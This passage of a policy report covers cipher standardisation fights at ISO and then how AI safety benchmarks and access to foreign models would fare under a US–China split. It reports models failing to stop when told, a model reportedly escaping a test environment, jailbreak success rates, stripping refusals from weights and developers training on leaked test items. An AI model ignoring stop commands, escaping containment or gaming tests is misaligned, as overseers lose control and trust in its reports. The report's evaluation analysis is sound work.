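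ISO's experts asked for a design rationale, in which a cipher's designers explain their choices and describe the attacks they tried. The NSA staff who edited the proposal first replied that this was not their job. The rationale they supplied in 2017 mostly cited other people's published work.

One dispute was over the safety margin. A cipher repeats a scrambling step many times, and its margin is the share of repetitions that known attacks cannot break. If a cipher has 40 repetitions and attacks can break 30, its margin is 25%. The NSA claimed margins averaging about 30% for Simon and Speck, and more than 25% in every case. Sceptical experts recalculated the margins from the NSA's own figures and got at most 18.2% for Speck and less than 28% for almost every version of Simon. The NSA replied that people had misread a cautious estimate as an exact figure, and changed the estimate.

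In the first ballot, 15 countries voted yes, 8 voted no and 26 abstained. The yes votes made up 65% of the votes cast, just short of two thirds. Support reached 68% in the second ballot, but the experts decided that serious objections remained, and it fell to 64% in the third. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, 8 of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, 4 voted to continue and 4 abstained.

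The NSA attested that it knew of no technique for exploiting either cipher, but at one meeting its staff refused to say whether it knew of attacks that outside researchers had not published. The answer mattered because an attack on a shortened version would not break the full cipher but would reduce its security margin. When the experts cancelled the project, they said they did not have enough information to trust the ciphers, but were not calling them insecure.

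The votes did not follow political alliances. In the first round of comments, in 2015, Russia supported the NSA's ciphers, Simon and Speck, while Norway and Germany, both American allies, objected. The refusal was also only partial, since a country that loses among specialists can sometimes find a committee with other priorities. In November 2018 ISO published standards from another committee that use the ciphers in radio tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. Dunkelman describes China trying something similar with quantum encryption. After failing in the cryptography group, it proposed a related standard to a neighboring group.

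### A hidden pattern in Russia's ciphers

Russia adopted a hash algorithm called Streebog in 2012 and a cipher called Kuznyechik in 2015. Both scramble their input with the same table of 256 numbers, called an S-box, which replaces 0 with 252, 1 with 238 and so on. A badly chosen table can make a cipher easy to break. The designers said they had generated tables at random until they found a good one.

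Léo Perrin, a French cryptographer, found that a short formula produces the whole table. About 2^1684 tables of this size are possible, but only about 2^82.6 fit this type of formula, so the chance of getting one at random is about 1 in 2^1601. Perrin compares this to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row (*On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, 2020).

The Russian delegation replied that every table has some structure if people look hard enough. That is a fair objection to Perrin's exact number, since he looked for patterns before calculating the odds, but it doesn't explain the result. Even if 2^1000 other types of formula would have seemed just as striking, the chance of finding any of them in a random table would be no more than about 1 in 2^601. The designers had also rejected tables without certain security properties, which narrows the choice, but a later paper by Perrin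 and two colleagues disputed that this could account for the pattern.

Perrin found no way to attack either algorithm with the formula, but he advised people not to use or standardise them until the designers explained the whole process. *Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog* (Yoshida and Hammell, 2019) records that delegates from Denmark, Austria, Britain, the United States, France and Germany asked for an explanation or more time at ISO's meeting in Tel Aviv in April 2019. Vasily Shishkin, speaking for Russia, argued that it would be "dumb" to weaken algorithms that protect Russia's own classified information. The cryptographer Tanja Lange pointed out that the United States had recommended Dual EC for its own government too.

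Six months later, the Russian delegation still could not show how it had made the table. It said it had lost the program. ISO cancelled the Kuznyechik project in October 2019. Streebog had entered an ISO standard a year earlier, shortly before Perrin published the formula.

The scrutiny protected foreigners more than Russians. Shishkin said the designers would have chosen a different table if they had known about the properties other researchers found in it. But by 2019, Russia and other former Soviet countries had built the algorithms into a lot of hardware and software, and the delegation said changing them would be very difficult.

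China fared better at the same meetings with its proposal for SM4, the once-secret algorithm used in WAPI. Dunkelman, who took part, says the Chinese delegation supplied all its design documents without being asked. ISO had combined the proposal with the one for Kuznyechik, and SM4 had to wait while the experts argued about the Russian table, but it became an international standard in June 2021 (ISO/IEC, 2021). Distrust of China did not prevent approval once outsiders could see how the algorithm worked and why its designers had made it that way.

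### How much of this pressure applies to AI models

AI models don't face the compatibility pressure that kept Wi-Fi and 5G standards from splitting. A laptop and an access point that use different security methods fail to connect, and the user notices at once. An American and a Chinese model can run side by side without following any common standard. DoorDash could deploy 25 Chinese model families even if each developer had tested for different dangers, or for none.

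Some parts of AI need to be compatible. Users want files that open in their existing software, and programmers want to change models without rewriting an application. Developers on both sides of a split would have good reason to keep using common file formats such as GGUF. But a model can load from a GGUF file whether or not it has been tested for safety.

Buyers could push developers to adopt a common test. If hospitals in Europe, banks in Singapore and American agencies all required results from the same test, most large developers would run it. But these requirements only influence developers that can sell to those buyers. A Chinese company whose models American agencies are barred from using would not win their business by meeting their testing requirements.

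Export encryption is a warning about keeping a weaker version for foreigners, though the comparison with AI is inexact. Weak encryption gave users less protection, whereas a less capable export model might be safer because it could do less harm. The risk would arise if the developer kept improving safeguards in the domestic version but not in the foreign one. Applications that can switch between models could then expose their users to the foreign version, much as web servers exposed theirs to old encryption.

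Open weights allow the kind of inspection that exposed the Russian table. Perrin worked from a published list of numbers without the designers' help, and a tester with downloaded weights can start the same way. But the table had 256 entries, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights. Testers can find bad behaviour by trying many prompts, but they cannot yet rule out a hidden trigger by examining the weights. This makes the equivalent of a design rationale more important, which for a model would include its training data, its safety training and the tests that went badly. Developers seldom publish all of this even without a split, and an access restriction would take away the weights as well.

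The 2024 exemption should help keep meetings open. Its definition of a standard includes rules for products and procedures for checking them, so a public method for testing AI models would probably qualify. When the Commerce Department announced the first version, it named artificial intelligence among the fields that standards shape, according to the Benton Institute's *Commerce Dept Clears Way for US Companies to More Fully Engage*. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* now explains the conditions to open-source projects.

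The exemption has gaps that matter more for AI than for 5G. It covers only lightly controlled technology, so details of a model that needs an export licence might not qualify. It doesn't lift China's travel curbs on AI staff or Treasury sanctions like those that led to the Linux maintainers' removal. It also applies only if the standard is meant to be published. Testers can publish a method for measuring whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but they may want to keep the questions secret because the answers are dangerous and developers could train models on the questions. A working technique for removing a model's safeguards has to stay private at least until the developer has had time to respond. If an American tester wants to discuss that technique with a blacklisted Chinese company, a lawyer may well decide that the exemption doesn't cover the conversation.

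## Whether test results stay comparable across separate benchmarks

Suppose an American laboratory reports that its model refused 95% of the dangerous requests on an American benchmark, and a Chinese laboratory reports 90% for its model on a Chinese one. These scores don't show which model is safer, because one set of requests may be harder to refuse than the other. Splitting ecosystems along national lines would produce more pairs of results like this. Little comparability would be lost, though, if developers already seldom report results on the same safety benchmarks. Statisticians can also sometimes put scores from different tests on one scale.

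### How common today's safety benchmarks are

Developers report many of the same capability benchmarks but few benchmarks on safety and related topics. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) checked which results the developers of seven leading models had published on nine benchmarks of each kind. The second group included WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons, and BBQ, which measures social bias. Developers had published 36 of the 63 possible capability results, but only 5 of the 63 possible results on safety and related topics. Three of those five were for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek-V3.2, the only Chinese model in the comparison, had none, and neither did Google's Gemini 3, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or xAI's Grok 4.1.

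The developers may still have tested these models thoroughly. Stanford HAI notes that they run internal evaluations and red-teaming but rarely publish the results on benchmarks that outsiders can compare. A split could hardly reduce this reporting, since there is so little of it. It would instead affect the outsiders who run one test on many models, who have to produce most of the comparable safety results.

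The benchmarks that researchers share come largely from a small group of institutions. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, combined a Stanford catalogue of 418 models with a public registry of 248 benchmarks and test datasets. They gave each benchmark an influence score, log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + GitHub stars), and divided that score equally among its authors' institutions. Of 424 institutions, the top three held about 49% of all influence and the leading one 31%. The most prolific developer, by comparison, made 17% of the models.

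Cebrian and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every institution has equal influence and close to 1 when one has nearly all of it. They got 0.89, but that may be too high, because a robustness check in the same paper starts from 0.675. The paper also reports that the squares of the institutions' shares add up to 0.042, although a single share of 31% would contribute 0.096 by itself. If 0.042 is right, the leading institution holds at most about 20%. Influence is concentrated by any of these measures, but perhaps much less than the headline figure suggests.

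China already helps produce these shared benchmarks. The United States, China and Britain together produced 83% of them, and Tsinghua and Peking universities are among the ten best-connected institutions. However, the registry favours English-language projects and only lists benchmarks with a public paper, code and data, so it misses many tests that government bodies and companies keep private. Of the 134 benchmarks that met the study's own criteria, only 17 specifically target bias or toxic language. The study is therefore better evidence about shared capability tests than about shared safety tests.

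### Similar methods, different questions

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, runs one of the country's main AI safety benchmarks. In November 2025 it compared Chinese and foreign tests. It found that they use similar methods but measure different things, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI. Foreign tests tend to emphasise severe future risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

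Chinese law explains much of this. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a company can't register a public chatbot until the model meets the internet regulator's standards, which put political security first. *ChineseSafe* (2024), a benchmark for Chinese-language models, accordingly includes political sensitivity alongside pornography and crime. It also covers homophones that Chinese internet users substitute for banned words to get past censors.

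Some test items would be scored the opposite way in another country. If a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, a test of compliance with Chinese rules would probably reward a refusal, while a Western test of factual accuracy would probably count it as a failure. Western tests also include political items, but on different subjects. For example, the AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and researchers, checks for false statements about how to vote, including in its Chinese-language version.

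Chinese and American testers ask much the same questions about cyber misuse. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and published full results in November 2025. People without expertise who asked for attack code got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to get around safeguards. CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

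Chinese tests have also moved towards the severe risks that CAICT described as a foreign concern. Version 2.0 of CAICT's benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, adds tests for deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as for AI agents and industries such as energy and finance. A Chinese standards body had already put more emphasis on loss of control and the misuse of open-source models in its September 2025 risk framework, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports tests of cyberattack skills, strategic deception, self-replication and other dangers.

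CAICT may not soon test everything in version 2.0 of its benchmark. The categories it announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of that version, according to AI Safety in China. The original 2024 version included items on seeking power and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter. But the results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations (invented facts) and coding models.

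*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at institutes in Beijing, is the most detailed Chinese test with public results. It covers 94 kinds of risk, from hate speech and "historical or political distortion" to power-seeking. One part tests whether an AI agent stops when a person tells it to, even if finishing the task would bring a reward. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro failed every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2% of the time.

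Tong and colleagues wrote some of their questions themselves and took others from existing sets. One of those sets, SOSBench, bases its questions on documents such as American drug schedules and World Health Organization disease classifications, so a Chinese safety benchmark now partly tests models against American rules. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, CAICT's researchers also cite German work on jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) and an international list of security flaws in language models. Chinese engineers are also proposing methods for use abroad. In July 2026, four engineers at China Mobile submitted a draft benchmark for the security of AI agents, with 55 metrics, to the body that writes the internet's technical standards (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*).

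None of this borrowing requires the two countries' testers to talk to each other, so it could continue under most restrictions, but it doesn't make their scores comparable. CAICT complained in a January 2026 report that even within China, institutions have not agreed on test methods, datasets or metrics, and that their results are hard to compare. Splitting the ecosystems along national lines would add to a problem that each country already has.

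### Putting two tests on one scale

The simplest way to keep results comparable is to run the same tests on every model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, did this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which compared a Chinese model with American ones. When testers cannot get every model, they can try to link scores from different benchmarks statistically.

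A common way to do so uses a formula named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each model an ability and each test item a difficulty, and then predicts:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering that item correctly. The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 60% chance means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5.

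The prediction depends only on the gap between a model's ability and an item's difficulty. If a tester added 5 to the difficulty of every item in a benchmark and to the ability of every model tested on it, the predictions would not change. Each benchmark therefore has its own arbitrary zero, and scores from two benchmarks cannot be compared until an anchor fixes the distance between their zeros. The anchor can be a model tested on both benchmarks or a set of items that appears in both.

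This invented example uses two test suites, A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, all items within a suite are equally difficult. Success means handling a request safely.

| Model | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Y | not tested | 70% |
| Z (the anchor) | 60% | 30% |

1. Z's odds of success are 1.5 on A (60/40) but only 0.43 on B (30/70). Since Z is the same model both times, B must be harder, by a factor of 3.5 in odds.
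2. Y's odds on B are 2.33 (70/30). On the easier suite A they would be 3.5 times as high, about 8.2.
3. X's odds on A are 1 (50/50). Y's odds are therefore about 8.2 times X's, on any item in either suite.

Y leads X by 365 points (400 × log₁₀ 8.17) on a scale where 400 points mean tenfold odds, as in chess ratings. Comparing 70% with 50% directly, as if the suites were equally hard, would have put the lead at 147 points. The link also implies that Y should score about 89% on suite A and X about 22% on suite B, which a tester could check later.

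Real test suites mix easy and hard items, so the tester needs to know which model was tested and how it did on each item, not just its overall percentage. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has published most of its results without naming the models. Those anonymous scores can't serve as anchors for comparing benchmarks.

### Where linking fails

An anchor corrects only for differences that make one suite harder for every model by the same factor, but most differences between national tests affect some models more than others.

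Language differences can distort the comparison. In the example, suppose suite B is in Chinese and Z learned mostly from English text. Z's 30% on B would then partly reflect poor Chinese. If Z would have scored 45% on the same items in English, B is only about 1.8 times as hard as A for a model fluent in both languages, and Y's odds are 4.3 times X's instead of 8.2. Language can also change how models rank. Stanford HAI reports that a regional Arabic model beat GPT-5.1 on a set of Arabic tests, and that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when a Slovenian test switched to a regional dialect.

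Translating test items can change what they measure, and the correct answer can differ between countries even when the wording stays the same. Chinese internet users write "river crab" to mean censorship because it sounds almost like the word for "harmony", the official euphemism. A Chinese item might test whether a model recognizes the pun, but a literal English translation would be a harmless question about a crab, and every model would pass. Advice on placing a bet with a private bookmaker is ordinary in London but could help someone break the law in Shanghai. Statisticians can look for such items by checking whether models of similar overall ability do unusually well or badly on them in one language. They then drop those items, which leaves fewer for linking scores across benchmarks.

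Contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training, causes a similar problem. If Z had trained on some of suite A's questions, its 60% would be too high, A would look easier than it is, and Y's lead over X would be too large, through no fault of X's developer. Benchmarks that anyone can download, such as ForesightSafety Bench, are especially vulnerable, and testers rarely have the training data to check.

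Differences in how hard testers push a model can matter even more. Tong and colleagues tested 18 models with harmful requests, first directly and then using five jailbreak methods. When asked directly, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max each gave harmful answers 0.33% of the time. With the jailbreaks, Kimi's rate rose to 0.73% and Qwen's to 11.07%, about 15 times Kimi's. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 1.33% to 30.47%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 2% to 0.27%. If one country's testers asked directly and the other's used jailbreaks, no single correction could reconcile their scores. The same is true of agent tests if only one side gives the agents web access or more time.

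Separate benchmarks can differ in how they score answers. MLCommons uses other AI models to decide which answers break its rules, and lists those models' errors among the sources of uncertainty. Two countries that used different judge models could score the same answer differently. MLCommons also grades systems relative to a reference group of currently accessible models, according to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. If different models were accessible in China and the United States, a grade of "Good" would mean different things in the two countries.

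Even a question set that both sides use may not make their results comparable. Almost every leading developer reports results on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and Tong and colleagues include it too. But they report a "violation rate" on GPQA of between 74% and 79% for 14 of 21 models, including 75.8% for GPT-5.2. A model that guessed blindly among the four possible answers would be wrong 75% of the time, and GPT-5.2 is far better than that at science. Either the team scored something other than ordinary accuracy or something went wrong.

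Another column of the same table lists most rates as whole percentages but two as 0.11 and 0.09, which probably mean 11% and 9%. A tester who wanted to use these results could settle both questions by emailing the researchers in Beijing, but under an exchange restriction might have to ask a lawyer first.

### How many anchors survive a split

With only one anchor, testers can't tell if it is misleading. Suppose they add a second anchor, W, to the example, and it scores 50% on both suites. Judged by W alone, the suites are equally hard and Y's odds are only 2.3 times X's, not 8.2. The testers now know that something is wrong, but not which anchor is misleading. With ten anchors, they could see which ones give different results from the rest.

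Small suites add random error. If A and B had 100 items each, the 95% range for Y's odds would run from about 3.6 to 19 times X's, even with a perfect anchor. Faulty questions add more noise to the link, because a better model is not reliably more likely to succeed on a question with no right answer. One review found that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular mathematics test, were invalid, according to xuanjin001's summary of the AI Index.

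Open-weight models are the best anchors for comparing results across separate benchmarks, because testers in both countries can run identical copies on any new test, even years later. Each new open-weight release could still serve as an anchor under separate hubs or a use restriction, provided researchers are allowed to download it.

An access restriction would cut off that supply, and the old anchors would become less useful as models improved. Suppose a new suite of 100 items is so hard that the newest model available on both sides gets only two right. One lucky guess more or less would change its score by half. The estimate of the suite's difficulty could easily be off by a factor of about four in either direction, compared with about 1.5 for an anchor that gets 50 right. Linking would therefore work fairly well in the first year of a split and get steadily worse. It would fail first on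 the hardest tests, which testers need for the most dangerous capabilities.

Tests of different things can't be linked, however many anchors they share. The Rasch formula gives each model one ability, but a model may be very good at refusing questions about banned political topics and bad at refusing questions about pathogens. Linking a political suite to a biological one would produce a number that doesn't measure the model's safety in either area. Linking national tests topic by topic makes more sense. Cyber misuse is the most promising topic, since Chinese and Western testers already ask for similar things. Compliance with national law has no common quantity to measure.

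### What independent benchmarks add

Separate benchmarks also have an advantage, because developers can train for a test they know buyers will look at, and a single worldwide test would strongly reward this. According to xuanjin001's summary, a model's standing on Arena, a popular leaderboard based on user votes, may partly reflect how well its developer has adapted to the platform.

A second test that the developer didn't prepare for can reveal whether a model has memorised leaked answers. Suppose X's developer trains it on leaked questions from suite A, and its score rises from 50% to 80%. If X had really improved that much, the anchor implies that it should now score about 53% on suite B. If it still scores about 22%, the testers have good reason to suspect that it memorised the answers. To check this, they need a copy of X and a trustworthy link between the suites. Without the link, a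 low score on B might just mean that B is hard.

Independent teams also look for different problems. Tong and colleagues built their test of stop commands because they found no standard one. Foreign companies that deploy Chinese models, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, can use it to learn whether an agent will stop when told to. They can also learn from CAICT's coding tests, but they would learn more if CAICT named the models.

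A split might well produce more benchmarks, because each country would want its own. In a simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, a small supply of new benchmarks was enough to prevent any single benchmark from dominating, while penalising overused ones made little difference. The first result is plausible, but the details are hard to believe, because the simulated field became much less concentrated when new benchmarks appeared at a rate of one per 10,000 evaluators, or about one per simulation.

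More benchmarks help only if someone maintains them. When Ding checked three Chinese safety benchmarks in mid-2025, only CAICT's was getting regular updates. SuperCLUE-Safety had not changed since January 2024, nor Flames since December 2023. That gave developers ample time to train on their questions, and most current models had no scores on either benchmark.

National tests can also encourage domestic companies to game them. Chinese companies register for CAICT's assessments months in advance, know the categories, and receive certificates. If customers asked only for the domestic certificate, a company would have little reason to care how its model did on a foreign test. The benefit of having different tests depends on running the same model through both, which would happen less often if buyers considered only their own country's test.

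Comparability also conflicts with protection against gaming. Tong and colleagues reuse GPQA and SOSBench, which statisticians could use as anchors, but a developer who has trained on those sets gets an unfair advantage on both countries' tests. Two suites with no questions in common are harder to game together, but testers can link their scores only through models that have taken both.

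## Who can test a foreign model after a split

Testers in two countries need to run some of the same models to link their test scores. They can do this with saved weights, but using a hosted model requires permission from its owner and sometimes from two governments. A ban on using foreign models would therefore interfere with testing much less than a decision by a government or company to stop publishing weights abroad.

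### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What a tester can do | What the tester cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Run any test in private, repeat it years later, study the model's internal calculations, remove its refusals to see what it can then do | See the training data, or test the filters on the developer's own service |
| Hosted model, ordinary account | Send prompts and score the answers, with the developer's filters in place | Hide the test questions from the owner, measure skills that refusals conceal, return to a version the owner has replaced |
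| Hosted model, by agreement with the owner | The same, with some filters switched off | Go beyond what the owner agrees to |
| No access | Read other people's results, test older or related models | Check any claim about the model itself |

A developer's filters run on its servers, outside the model, and block some requests and answers. They add to the refusals that the developer trained into the weights.

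Safeguards can make a model harder to test. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. The refusals are a good result for Claude's safeguards, but they meant SaferAI could not measure what Claude could do if someone got past those safeguards.

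For its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. A Chinese institute is unlikely to receive these versions, and testing the filtered ones would probably lead it to underestimate what American models can do.

Testers who have a model's weights don't need anyone's permission, but they need hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At one byte each, they take 2.8 terabytes, about 200 times as much as the compressed SEA-LION model that fits on a home computer. A university without that much hardware could rent K3 from a hosting company in its own country, and Moonshot would not see the university's questions.

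Rented open-weight models can also be cheap to test. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the cost of one attempt at a long simulated cyberattack. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small team could run about 70 attempts on DeepSeek's model for the price of one on Claude.

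### Saved copies and models that never arrive

If the United States banned companies from deploying Qwen but still allowed downloads for research, an American tester could keep a copy and run new tests on it as they were developed. This would be useful because some flaws are discovered late. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and a tester who later suspected a particular hidden behaviour could test the saved copy for it.

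A saved copy of a model is much weaker evidence about that model's successor. In October 2026 Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, built by training K3 further. According to Maier, Moonshot measured the new model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it. A tester who had only K3 would overestimate how well K3.1 Pro can hack. If Moonshot had made the new model better at hacking, the same tester would have underestimated the danger.

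Companies may withhold weights without a government order. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy under which it decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). For each risk area (cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control), DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones. If a model matches the closed leaders in any area, DeepSeek will publish its weights only if an analysis shows that it stays safely below critical danger thresholds.

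The models that foreign testers most want to examine would then be the most likely to stay on DeepSeek's servers. Keeping them there could well prevent some misuse. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analysis for the strongest models. Foreign testers would have to use the hosted version or trust DeepSeek's conclusion.

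Some testers may be reluctant to use a foreign developer's hosted service. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI downloaded the Z.ai and DeepSeek models from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers and sent nothing to either company's service. It could not do that with a model available only through DeepSeek's service.

### The July 2026 test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. Moonshot put the model online on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which mainly reports two tests.

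ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. CAISI scores up to 16 milestones per flaw, from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the program, so partial progress earns points.

The other test simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts.

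| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws turned into a complete attack | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 on average |

The 76.2% average comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 completed the full network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders and had a route deliberately built in for the attacker, so real company networks would be harder to break into.

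K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The test can't show whether American safeguards would have done better, because the institutes switched off the American models' filters to measure their full skill.

UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". Their estimate of K3's overall hacking skill is based only on ExploitBench, so it has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. They don't explain what was wrong with the setup. Sending test questions to a developer's servers reveals them to the developer, which may have been part of the problem.

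The leading American models in the comparison are unnamed, which makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. K3 scored six to nine points lower. The two reports may have used slightly different setups, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier one and 24% in the later one, but the difference is small. K3 was far behind the best American models but fairly close to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were already on sale, though customers get those with the filters on.

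Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed confirms. UK AISI had said it would then test K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. That would have added 70 shorter cyber tasks and shown whether K3 also trails the closed leaders by four to seven months, as the institute found those two models do. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. By late November, the blog where UK AISI announces its results listed no such test. The joint assessment, last updated on 12 August, has no results from the weights either.

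In August a researcher outside the joint assessment reported that K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. The joint assessment contains no report of such an escape.

If outsiders can access the hosted model, testing it first does give them time to raise an alarm before an irreversible release of the weights. The institutes published their results four days before the deadline for releasing the weights, when Moonshot could still have withheld them. Moonshot planned the same 11-day gap between hosting and release for K3.1 Pro, which it hosted from 24 October and promised to release by 4 November.

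### What CAISI's tests of Chinese models measure

CAISI had more control when it tested GLM-5.2 from the weights. It ran a version with rounded weights because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from GLM-5.2's Hugging Face page. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt, so a tester who had the weights but not the page might have underestimated the model's ability in mathematics.

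GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how a request was worded. CAISI sent it 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. In ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit step by step, without saying why, it never refused. This agrees with SaferAI's findings. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. It also resisted all 31 public attacks that try to take over an AI agent by hiding instructions in emails or documents.

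CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of American models is uneven. CAISI tested the American models with their filters on, as customers get them, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters Z.ai may use on its own service. It acknowledges that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the difference for a business choosing between hosted services. It also understates the danger from a criminal who has the weights, because CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place and the criminal could remove them.

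CAISI's earlier work on DeepSeek mixes safety with commercial rivalry. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the models lag behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption". A model's price and popularity have little to do with whether it is safe. But the security findings are serious whatever the motive for publishing them. According to Just Security, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

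Khanna complains that CAISI now publishes too little. A White House plan required CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and for alignment with Communist Party positions, and in December 2025 it published such results for Kimi K2 Thinking. Khanna cites reports that the latest evaluations omit this subject and that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. One CAISI head lost the job after four days in April 2026, and the next resigned in July after three months.

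Politics can therefore affect what an official tester looks for and what it publishes. With an open-weight model, others can repeat the official test or run the one the government dropped. If CAISI were the only American body with access to a Chinese model, the public would learn only what CAISI could publish.

### Chinese tests of American models

American weights are scarcer than Chinese ones at the top end, so Chinese testers rely more on hosted models. The 2025 and 2026 versions of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report show how quickly this dependence has grown:

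| | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 18 | 13 |
| American models | 9 | 5 |
| American models with downloadable weights | 4, all from Meta's Llama family | 1, Google's Gemma-3-27B |
| American models available only as hosted services | 5 | 4: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 |

If American companies had cut off the laboratory in July 2025, it would still have had four American models to test, including one with 405 billion weights. By February 2026, it would have had only Gemma, which has 27 billion weights and is far less capable than the four hosted models.

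The 2025 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sorted models into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached red, which means that the developer should suspend development or deployment. Most were yellow for persuasion, and none was yellow for hacking. The laboratory ran some of its tests on Inspect, free software from UK AISI that it could keep using after most kinds of split.

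The 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers hacking in more detail. The models it tested solved easy and medium security puzzles but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. Tests like these have to keep up with new models, because a Chinese risk report that covered only old or small American models would give its readers, including Chinese officials, a poor idea of what the newest ones can do.

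The Beijing consultancy Concordia AI tests models repeatedly through the year. Its monitoring platform began in 2025 with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform combines scores for dangerous skills and safeguards into a risk index. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform moved to a new version in July, so part of that rise may come from changes in the tests.

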